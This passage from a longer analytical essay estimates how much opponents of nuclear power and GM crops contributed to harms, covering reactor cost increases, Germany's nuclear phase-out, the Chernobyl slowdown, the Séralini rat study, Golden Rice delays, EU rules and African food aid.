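The actual increase was a factor of 3.8. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the later start accounts for about 52 percent of the rise and the longer construction for about 34 percent, leaving 14 percent unexplained. The 25 percent increase that the Breakthrough Institute links to Calvert Cliffs would be about a sixth of the total rise on the same scale.

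The division so far rests on measured correlations. The next two steps are judgement, because nobody has measured how much of the 86 percent came from rules or how many of the rules came from critics. Komanoff blamed both rules and bad management, which suggests that rules caused perhaps half to two-thirds of the 86 percent. Critics might have prompted a quarter to a half of the rules by winning lawsuits, raising problems in hearings and keeping the regulator under political pressure. Multiplied together, these shares imply that critics caused roughly 10 to 30 percent of the rise in overnight cost.

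Montgomery and Quirk thought that rules won by intervenors were the largest cause of cost increases after 1970, so they would probably have put the critics' share higher. It would be lower if the regulator would have adopted the same rules a few years later anyway, as it might well have done after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island. Some of the critics' share also paid for fixing real faults, such as weaknesses in emergency cooling, so the part due to exaggerated fears must be smaller.

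## What replaced nuclear power, and the harm it did

When critics push up the price of a reactor, the electricity company or its customers pay. Health and the climate suffer only if somebody burns more fossil fuel as a result. Before anyone can charge that damage to the critics, four things have to be true:

- Critics changed what a government or a company did.
- Fewer reactors ran because of it.
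- Fossil fuel supplied the missing electricity.
- The extra pollution killed people or warmed the climate.

If critics account for a third of the reactors that a country lost, and coal replaced two-thirds of the lost electricity, the critics are responsible for two-ninths (one-third times two-thirds) of the harm coal would have done if it had replaced all of that electricity.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

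The last link is the firmest. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
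| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European power plants, and most of the deaths are from air pollution. The nuclear figure covers the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, in March 2011. Dividing 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced from 1965 to 2021 gives 0.028 deaths per TWh.

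Many opponents of nuclear power think 433 is far too low. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years. But even if Chernobyl killed 50,000 people, the nuclear rate would be 0.54, still about one forty-fifth of the rate for coal. The coal rate may also be too low. Newer research finds air pollution more harmful than the 2007 study assumed, and Our World in Data calculates that the true worldwide rate for coal could be four to nine times higher.

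### Germany's closures after 2011

Germany is the clearest test of the other links, because its government closed working reactors for political reasons. Campaigners had protested at nuclear sites there since the 1970s. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the deadline into the 2030s. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people demonstrated, and Merkel shut eight of the 17 reactors and returned to the 2022 deadline. The last three closed in April 2023.

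The campaigners clearly influenced this decision, although it took an accident to bring it about. They also had public support, with 81 percent of Germans backing the phase-out in a 2015 survey. The Greens were no longer outside critics by the time they were negotiating closure dates in government.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of power plants' output from 2015 to 2017, along with electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and plant features. They treated each cross-border power connection as a plant so the model could predict imports too. On records held back from training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent in their annual output.

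They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017. One run used the actual closures. In the other, the ten reactors that closed in that period kept producing at 80 percent of capacity, which left less demand for the other plants to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

The closures removed 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Most of the other 6 TWh probably came from brown coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from electricity rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. That estimate is plausible, because applying the death rates in the table above to the same extra coal and gas gives roughly 900 deaths.

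| Effect of the phase-out | Billions of 2017 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (parts do not add exactly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

### Why the estimate fell

The version the three economists published in 2022 puts the cost at only €3 billion to €8 billion a year (about $3.4 billion to $9 billion at 2017 exchange rates), according to Makarin, Qian and Wang's *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024). The most likely reason for the drop is how it treats deaths from air pollution, which made up over 70 percent of the original total and depended heavily on two choices.

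The estimated cost depends on how deaths are counted and the value placed on a life. In 2019 Jarvis and colleagues based their main estimate on each plant's reported emissions. A second method, which used pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres, halved the cost of the deaths to $4.3 billion a year. The main estimate valued a life at $7.9 million. With $3 million, one of the lowest values they had seen for Germany, the total fell to $6.4 billion.

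The total also falls to $10.4 billion if the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. Making all three changes would bring it to about $4 billion, close to the bottom of the later range. The cost is therefore much less certain than the single figure of $12 billion suggests, but it is substantial under every combination of these changes.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be to justify the cost of the phase-out. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimates of the cost of Fukushima are about $750 billion, so the closures would break even only if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an equally costly accident in Germany. If the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, the chance would still have to be about one in ten.

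The real chance was much smaller. One estimate they cite gives even odds of an accident on that scale, somewhere in the world, every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its proportional share of that risk was at most a 1 percent chance over 21 years. Someone could still prefer the closures, but only if they dreaded a single catastrophe about ten times as much as the same number of scattered deaths, even at the lowest estimate of the closures' cost.

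Judged by expected harm, closing the reactors early was overcautious. Reactors do melt down, so the risk of accidents was real, but it was a mistake not to weigh that risk against the risks of coal.

### Did renewables fill the gap?

Other estimates of the harm in Germany vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that supports nuclear power, claims 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. The annual figures from Jarvis and colleagues imply about 7,500 deaths and 250 million tonnes by the end of 2017.

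Estimates of the harm vary, in large part because they make different assumptions about what replaced nuclear power. WePlanet attributes 98 percent of the replacement power to coal until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues attribute about two-thirds to coal. Their method is better because it predicts how each plant would have responded.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that the damage was small or temporary. In *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, Kunz and Weigt reviewed the years 2011 to 2013 and found modest effects on electricity prices and slight rises in both fossil and renewable output. A later study, *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. After the phase-out began, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the mix's, mainly because of coal. The gap had closed by 2023, as German renewables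 grew faster.

In the year after Germany closed its last reactors, coal use fell and the country's total emissions dropped by about 10 percent, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear exit one year after*. But electricity demand also fell, and Germany went from exporting 21 TWh of electricity to importing 22 TWh.

The reactors could still have been useful. Germany got 43 percent of its electricity from fossil fuels in 2024, according to Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues in *Perspectives on nuclear power*. A reactor still running that year would have replaced some of that, unless keeping it had led Germany to build less wind and solar power. Germany may well have built somewhat less, since the government raised its 2020 renewables target from 30 to 35 percent of electricity after deciding on the phase-out. But even when Jarvis and colleagues attributed that whole increase to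 the phase-out, it offset only about 15 percent of the phase-out's cost.

### Shutdowns in the United States and Japan

Closing a reactor does much less damage where gas replaces it than where coal does. When a large nuclear plant in California shut down in 2012, gas plants in the same state replaced its output, which raised generating costs and carbon dioxide emissions, according to Makarin and colleagues' summary of Davis and Hausman (2016). Gas causes roughly a ninth as many deaths as coal per unit of electricity, so the closure probably harmed health far less than a similar one in Germany.

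Severnini (2017) found that when reactors in the Tennessee Valley shut down in the 1980s, coal plants made up most of the lost output. Severnini also found that particle pollution rose around those plants and that babies in the worst affected places weighed less at birth.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that electricity became more expensive after Japan shut its reactors following Fukushima, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. Jarvis and colleagues describe this result but did not include such deaths in their German total. Wholesale prices in Germany rose by only 3.9 percent, though, and the wholesale price is only about a quarter of what German households pay for electricity.

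### Chernobyl and the 389 missing reactors

Makarin and colleagues offer by far the largest estimate of the harm. They calculate that the slowdown in nuclear building after Chernobyl cost the world 318 million years of life. First they compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after 1986 in 34 countries. Growth fell by 0.301 reactors per country per year, so over 38 years:

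0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 reactors

To estimate how many years of life each unbuilt plant would have saved, they compared satellite measurements of haze over the nearest city before and after a nuclear plant opened. With China excluded, haze fell by about a fifth. They converted this drop into fine-particle pollution, then into life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people affected. This gave 816,058 years of life per plant, or about 318 million for all 389.

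The economist who reviewed the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) thought the index linking pollution to life expectancy was on the high side, but considered it "almost certainly correct" that Chernobyl killed many more people by slowing the building of reactors than it did directly. He may be right, but the figure of 318 million is much less well supported.

The standard error on the 0.301 is 0.127, so chance alone could put the number of missing reactors anywhere from about 70 to 710. The calculation also seems to mix two units. The 389 are reactors, but the 816,058 years are the benefit of opening a whole plant, and many plants have several reactors. If the missing plants had two reactors each, there would be about 195 plants and the total would be halved.

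The estimated benefit per plant, 816,058 years of life, also looks high. A large reactor produces about 7.5 TWh a year. If it replaces coal power that causes 25 deaths per TWh, and each death shortens a life by ten years, it saves about 75,000 years of life over four decades, less than a tenth of the estimate. Even at 224 deaths per TWh, the highest rate that Our World in Data considers possible for coal, it would save only about 670,000 years.

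The most doubtful assumption is that the growth of the early 1980s would have continued. The United States accounts for 173 of the missing reactors and 141 million of the lost years of life, according to a separate projection of its earlier growth. But the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* records that American companies started building no new reactors between 1977 and 2013. The reactors that opened in the 1980s were the last of a wave ordered years earlier. This is hard to see in the number of operating reactors, which keeps rising for about a decade after orders stop. Even without Chernobyl, the American total would have levelled off around 1990.

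Forecasts from the boom years also overestimated demand. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. According to Scientific American, about 500 could have supplied the electricity Americans actually used on average.

Without the American share, 177 million years of life remain, or about 88 million if each missing plant had two reactors. Makarin and colleagues write that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally". They note that their pollution data start in 2001 and that they could not measure the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. Makarin lists the paper on his website, under *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, with a note that a major revision is coming.

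Their point about safety is stronger. Countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running longer, often past the planned retirement date. Older designs are expected to suffer core damage about 1,000 times per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 times for newer ones. Opposition to new reactors may therefore have made the average operating reactor more dangerous, though it also meant there were fewer reactors that could have an accident.

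### Did fossil-fuel companies pay for the opposition?

If coal and oil interests turned governments against nuclear power, they share the blame for what followed. Makarin and colleagues matched fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations with about 37,000 votes and absences by members of Congress on nuclear bills. Members who received more of this money became less likely than others to support nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and mainly on close votes. In the 1986 election cycle, fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 percent relative to those of other firms, though this estimate is imprecise.

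British coal miners had a similar interest. After Chernobyl, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The mining-sponsored members did not give more speeches about health and hospitals, so a general concern for public safety probably does not explain the change.

This is fair evidence that people with a stake in fossil fuels took advantage of the accident, but not that they created the protest movement. Makarin and colleagues could not observe gifts to environmental groups and give only a few examples. The head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth in 1970, according to a book on oil politics that they cite. The Sierra Club, another American environmental group, accepted $25 million from an energy company between 2007 and 2010, three decades after the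 last American reactor order of the boom years. Neither gift shows that a group changed its position for money.

The votes also came too late to explain much of the American decline. By 1983, delays and cancellations already affected nearly 45 percent of all the capacity companies had ordered, according to Power Magazine.

### The critics' defence

The critics' best reply is that cost would have stopped many reactors anyway. Weak demand, poor management and high interest rates contributed to American cancellations, and critics caused perhaps 10 to 30 percent of the rise in construction costs. Scientific American cites a 2010 National Research Council study which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Companies cancelled about that many reactors, which might have prevented a similar number of deaths if they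 had all opened and replaced coal. If critics were responsible for 10 to 30 percent of those deaths, their share would be hundreds a year, or perhaps one or two thousand. The real figure is probably lower, because the country did not need all that electricity.

Cost is also the main argument against new reactors today. Weibezahn and colleagues cite estimates of $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour for a new American-style large reactor, compared with $38 to $78 for large solar farms and $37 to $86 for onshore wind. These figures exclude the cost of backing up solar and wind when output is low. New reactors still played only a marginal role when the group included storage and other ways of balancing supply in its models.

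That does not excuse closing existing reactors, because their owners have already paid to build them. A German reactor cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping all 17 running longer would have required about €8.5 billion of investment, little more than one year's cost of the phase-out at the top of their later range.

Another defence of early campaigners is that few people worried about the climate in the 1970s. This is a good defence against blame for carbon emissions, since whether they were overcautious depends on what they knew at the time. It is weaker on air pollution, because environmental groups already knew that coal smoke was harmful and were campaigning for controls on it. Yet many leading environmentalists of the period openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel", according to *The Subnational Political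 Economy of Power Plants* (2020). By 2011, when Germany closed its first eight reactors, the dangers of both climate change and coal smoke were well known.

### Who had changed their minds by 2026

Several governments have turned back towards nuclear power, though Denmark still bans it. Weibezahn and colleagues list Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland among the countries that want to expand it, and France and Finland among those that want to keep what they have. Sweden's change is the most striking because a 1980 referendum there had started a retreat from nuclear power. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes a further push towards nuclear power.

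Germany's reactors remain shut, and its leaders disagree about the nuclear exit. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz criticised the exit and said it had long-term strategic consequences, according to Brussels Signal (2026). Three months later a former finance minister defended it, according to the Brussels Signal headline *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026).

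Environmental groups are also split over nuclear power. WePlanet campaigns for it, while Greenpeace and the veteran British campaigner Jonathon Porritt still oppose it. In *Chernobyl + 40*, Porritt argues that solar panels can be producing electricity within months, whereas a reactor takes eight years on average. He also points to the Russian drone that tore a hole in Chernobyl's protective shield in February 2025. The argument about speed applies only to new reactors and is no reason to close existing ones. The risk of attack applies to both. The German cost estimates do not include that risk, and they either predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or use data from before it.

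## Claims against genetically modified crops, tested one by one

Opponents of nuclear power were at least worried about a real hazard, since reactors can melt down. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops have raised several separate worries, often together. In August 2026, 61 Malaysian groups objected to a field trial of GM rice, citing risks to food safety, the environment and farmers (Ng, 2026, *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial*). The evidence differs from claim to claim.

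A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have changed by genetic engineering. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and two traits still dominate:

- Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium. The plant makes a protein that binds to the gut of certain insects and kills them. Mammals lack the matching receptors and digest the protein.
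- Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need. The crop has a bacterial version of the enzyme that still works, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

### Harm to people who eat them

The worry about food was reasonable at first. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans, and tests in 1996 showed that the soybeans contained the nut's main allergen. The company dropped the product.

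Twenty years later, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications and reported no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones (*Genetically Engineered Crops*, National Academies, 2016). The committee looked at feeding experiments and livestock records. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had mostly avoided it. Cancer, kidney disease and autism had not risen faster in North America. The comparison would probably have caught a large effect though, as the committee said, it could have missed a small or slow one.

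The European Commission reached the same view while many EU governments were blocking GM crops. *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (European Commission, 2010) summarises 50 projects, which together cost €200 million. According to Farm Progress (2010), the Commission found no scientific evidence that GM organisms pose higher risks for food or the environment than conventional ones.

The food-safety warning was wrong about the crops people have been eating, but the Brazil nut soybean is a good reason to keep testing new ones.

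### The Séralini rats

The most famous evidence for the warning came from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen and a long-standing critic of GM crops. In September 2012 he and his colleagues published a two-year study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They reported that rats died sooner and grew more tumours if they ate NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize, or drank water containing Roundup. Journalists who wanted an early copy had to agree not to show it to other scientists. The paper's photographs of rats with enormous tumours circulated worldwide, and Kenya banned imports of GM food two months later.

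The team divided 200 rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females. One group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three ate GM maize as 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet, three ate GM maize sprayed with Roundup in the same proportions, and three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing different doses of Roundup.

Ten rats are too few. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with as many as seven of ten in a treated group. Suppose the treatment did nothing, and nine of those 20 rats were going to die early anyway. The probability that seven or more of the nine would be in the treated group is:

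(5,400 + 450 + 10) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 3.5 percent

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were nine treated groups of each sex, which gave the researchers 18 chances to find such a gap. They also compared all nine female groups with the same ten controls. If those ten happened to be long-lived, every treated female group would look unhealthy.

Another weakness was the choice of Sprague-Dawley rats. Most of them develop tumours within two years on any diet, so a real effect would have to be distinguished from a high and variable background rate. The international guideline for cancer studies is at least 50 animals of each sex in each group. The harm also did not rise steadily with the dose, and in some treated groups fewer males died early than among the controls.

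Séralini replied that Monsanto's own study of NK603 had used the same strain and taken measurements from equally small groups. This is a fair complaint about industry testing. But Monsanto's study ended after 90 days, before most such tumours appear, and its weaknesses don't make his results more reliable.

The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study in November 2012. A year later the journal's editor retracted it, saying that he had found no fraud but that the results were inconclusive. Séralini's defenders objected, with some justification, that inconclusive papers normally stay in print and that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper in 2014 without reviewing its scientific content again.

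European governments then paid for better experiments. In the largest, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) fed NK603 maize to rats for two years. They used a strain less prone to tumours and put 50 animals of each sex in each group of the cancer study. They found no adverse effects, whether or not farmers had sprayed the maize with Roundup. A six-month French study of two GM maizes also found none. These experiments didn't repeat the earlier test in which rats drank Roundup, and the safety of glyphosate remains in dispute. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, but European and American regulators disagreed.

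### Wildlife

In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University fed monarch caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from Bt maize. Within four days 44 percent had died, compared with none of those that ate leaves without the pollen. Field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars seldom encounter that much pollen outdoors, and that the risk was negligible except with one highly toxic type of maize, which companies soon withdrew.

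Herbicide-tolerant crops may have done monarchs more damage. Glyphosate kills milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat, and Pleasants and Oberhauser (2013) estimated that the American Midwest lost 58 percent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. The National Academies committee did not consider this a proven cause of the butterfly's decline. British trials in about 200 fields gave clearer results in 2003. Fields of herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies than conventional fields. GM maize fields had more weeds than conventional ones, because the usual maize herbicide killed more of them.

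Campaigners were right that GM farming could harm wildlife, but the harm came from spraying. Bt crops often help wildlife because farmers use less insecticide on them.

### Resistant weeds and insects

Critics correctly warned from the start that weeds would evolve to survive a herbicide used on the same fields every year. Monsanto scientists argued in 1997 that this was unlikely with glyphosate, but resistant horseweed appeared in American soybean fields in 2000, and resistant Palmer amaranth, a much more damaging weed, appeared a few years later. The National Academies committee called resistance a major agricultural problem. Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides. One of these herbicides, dicamba, drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017.

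Insects also evolved resistance to Bt crops, but more slowly. American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby, so that the few resistant insects would mostly mate with susceptible ones. Where farmers neglected these refuges, as many did in India, resistance spread. By 2020 researchers had recorded 26 cases in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective.

Neither problem is unique to genetic engineering. Weeds also become resistant where farmers spray conventional crops. *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a European law, states that the danger exists "regardless of the breeding technique". But herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged millions of farmers to rely on one chemical, and of the critics' warnings, this one has held up best.

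Supporters of GM crops were also wrong in predicting much larger harvests. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the National Academies found no substantial increase in yields.

### Who controls the seed

Four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. In the United States, according to government economists, the price of seed for crops grown mainly as GM varieties rose 463 percent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose 56 percent. Patents also stop farmers from saving GM seed to replant. Critics were broadly right about these points, although mergers and patents affect conventional seed too, and some of the price increase reflects traits that farmers want. But the claim that Bt cotton drove Indian farmers to suicide was false. Researchers who examined the figures in 2008 found no surge in suicides after the crop was introduced.

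The Malaysian groups' main concern, that GM rice will contaminate other rice, also has a precedent. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in the American long-grain crop. Europe and Japan restricted imports, and Bayer later agreed to pay about 11,000 farmers up to $750 million. Nobody was known to have fallen ill. The farmers lost money because foreign buyers refused GM food, so earlier warnings about its safety had contributed to the losses.

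### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

White rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within 12 months. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which turned the grains yellow and gave "Golden Rice" its name.

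Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that about 1.4 million years of life had been lost in India because of a ten-year delay. That is 140,000 a year, below the range of 200,000 to 1.4 million years of healthy life that Stein and colleagues (2006) estimated Golden Rice could save India annually. But the calculation rests on the questionable assumption that the rice had been ready since the early 2000s.

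The first version of Golden Rice had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. A version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005. Breeders then spent years crossing one form of it into local varieties, but field trials showed that it yielded less than ordinary rice. Indian scientists later traced stunted growth in their own plants to the new DNA, which had been inserted in the middle of a gene that the plant needed. The International Rice Research Institute had to switch to another form, GR2E.

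| Period | What held Golden Rice back |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Too little beta-carotene |
| 2005–2014 | Breeding, then poor yields in field trials |
| 2014–February 2017 | Breeding and testing the replacement |
| February 2017–July 2021 | Philippine safety reviews, which campaigners contested |
| July 2021–April 2024 | Seed production and small plantings |
| From April 2024 | A court order |

The Philippines was the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. In a court decision, Ong (2024) recounts how Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, opposed it at every stage. Some of their objections were about the crop's usefulness. For example, they cited Indian evidence that the beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged the rice safe in 2018, according to PhilRice, the government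 institute that developed it with the International Rice Research Institute.

The groups petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, and it sent the case to the Court of Appeals. In April 2024 that court revoked the planting permit and stopped work on both Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. Bautista reported in the Philippine *Inquirer* that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects. No crop, including conventional ones, could meet that standard. Even the precautionary principle, in its Rio version, doesn't make doubt a sufficient reason to act. A ban that leaves children short of vitamin A also has risks.

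In 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court halted trials of a genetically modified eggplant and temporarily blocked all new GM applications in the country. It set the ruling aside less than eight months later because the trials had already finished.

In August 2024 the Court of Appeals upheld its order against both crops, and PhilRice appealed. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and the order remained in force, according to a US government report covered in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice without dates or details, and the phrase may refer to the earlier decisions. In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved a different GM rice, high in iron and zinc, as ISAAA's *The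 Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports. MASIPAG wants that rice suspended too.

Opponents appear to be responsible for a fairly small share of the delay to Golden Rice. If the court order against the crop has stood throughout 2026, that accounts for a little over two and a half of the 26 years since the rice was invented. Adding the whole Philippine review, which would have taken some time anyway, brings the total to about seven years. Protesters also destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but the loss was small. Stone and Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, found little support for the claim that activists had caused the delay up to 2016.

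Potrykus blamed regulation, which he said had delayed the rice by more than ten years. Strict rules made it expensive to develop several forms of the rice at once, and choosing the wrong one early on set the project back. Campaigners had helped to bring about those rules, so their indirect share of the delay could be larger than seven years suggests. Still, developing a plant that worked took most of the first 14 years.

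The benefit lost since then is also uncertain. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice. Greenpeace argues for more varied diets, which would be better for children who can get them. But its complaint about "foreign corporations" doesn't fit a crop developed by public institutes, and it's hard to see how stopping the rice would make anyone's diet more varied. Since at least April 2024, opponents have been a direct cause of the delay, citing safety concerns that the evidence doesn't support.

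### European rules since 1990

The European Community passed its first law on releasing GM organisms in 1990 and approved imports of herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1996. That year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and public trust in official assurances about food was low. In 1998 governments stopped approving new GM crops.

A stricter law followed in 2001, and rules on tracing and labelling followed in 2003. Approvals resumed in 2004. In 2006, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the freeze had caused undue delay. The ruling made little difference to European farmers, because governments kept deadlocking over new crops. Only one genetically modified crop, a Bt maize called MON810, has been grown in Europe for long, mostly in Spain.

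In 2015 the European Union let countries ban GM cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show a safety risk. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out. These opt-outs were more candid than the earlier bans, since a government could now admit that it didn't want the crops.

Gene editing reopened the argument because it can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species, and the result may be impossible to tell from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that the 2001 law covered these newer techniques. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for them, and Parliament and the member states adopted a replacement on 17 June 2026.

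The new European law exempts edited plants from the GM rules if they could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding and the changes stay within set limits on size and number. All other edited plants remain under those rules, as does any plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or make a known insecticide. The provision on herbicide tolerance reflects the critics' warning about resistant weeds.

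Opponents accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Their old concern about ownership also influenced the law. Companies may patent edited plants but not traits that occur in nature, and farmers keep the right to save and replant seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

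The new law does not loosen the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, because, according to its preamble, they "might bear specific risks". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own research and with the National Academies' advice to judge a new crop by its traits, whatever method produced it. Europe has been overcautious about the safety of GM food, and still is for these crops. Even edited plants must wait until 17 July 2028 for the new rules to apply, according to the European Commission.

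## How European restrictions reached African farms

Europeans could refuse GM crops with little harm to themselves because they already had plenty to eat. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that refusing them did Africans far more harm. In his account, rich countries that had become well fed by using modern farm science then turned against it and encouraged Africans to reject it too, when African farming produced about 20 percent less per person than in 1970.

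European opposition could have influenced African governments in several ways. Governments might have feared losing export sales, copied restrictive laws, listened to foreign campaigners or worried about the safety of food aid. The export explanation largely fails its best test, which comes from an earlier paper by Paarlberg himself.

### Few exports were at risk

European buyers sometimes turned away GM food. In 1998 the European Union stopped buying bulk maize from the United States, which cost American exporters $250 million a year. One private importer rejected beef from Namibia because the cattle had eaten GM maize from South Africa. In *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, Paarlberg (2006) asked how much African countries would lose if such buyers rejected everything that might be GM.

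He began with every food and feed crop that farmers anywhere grew commercially in GM form. He added all animals, meat and dairy products, since livestock might have eaten GM feed, and honey, since bees might have visited GM plants. Then he used trade records for 2003 to see how much of this 16 African countries exported, and how much went to Europe, Asia or the Arab world, where buyers were most likely to object. These are seven of the 16:

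| Country | All farm exports ($ million) | "Possibly GM" exports ($ million) | Share of farm exports at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,291 | 15 | 0% |
| Zambia | 119 | 5 | 0% |
| Uganda | 116 | 8 | 0% |
| Namibia | 226 | 88 | 0% |
| Zimbabwe | 721 | 68 | 1% |
| Egypt | 938 | 80 | 9% |
| Sudan | 389 | 146 | 38% |

Sudan's figure is misleading because it consists almost entirely of live animals sold to Arab countries, mainly sheep and camels that had probably never eaten maize or soy. That leaves only Egypt with much to lose. In the other 14 countries the share was 3 percent or less. Africa's most valuable export crops, such as coffee, tea and cocoa, had no commercial GM varieties, and most of the "possibly GM" goods went to other African countries. A government worried about exports therefore had more reason to consider its neighbours' rules than Europe's.

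Trade figures for 2003 can't show exports that a country hoped to develop later, or damage to its reputation. *Genetically modified crops in Africa* (Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethiopia adopted strict rules in 2009 partly to protect its name as a supplier of organic produce, including coffee. An organic buyer might avoid a country that grows GM maize even if its coffee is unmodified. Governments can also act on a mistaken fear as readily as on a sound one, so Europe may have influenced African policy even where little money was at stake.

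### The food aid of 2002

In 2001 and 2002 a drought in southern Africa put 15 million people at risk of hunger. The United States offered maize, some of it GM. Zambia refused it, and other governments accepted it only if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant the kernels.

Paarlberg describes the milling condition as partly a commercial precaution. If farmers planted the American maize, GM plants might spread through the local crop, and European buyers might then refuse African maize, or meat from animals that had eaten it. Milling removed that danger and let people eat the grain, but it took extra money and organisation.

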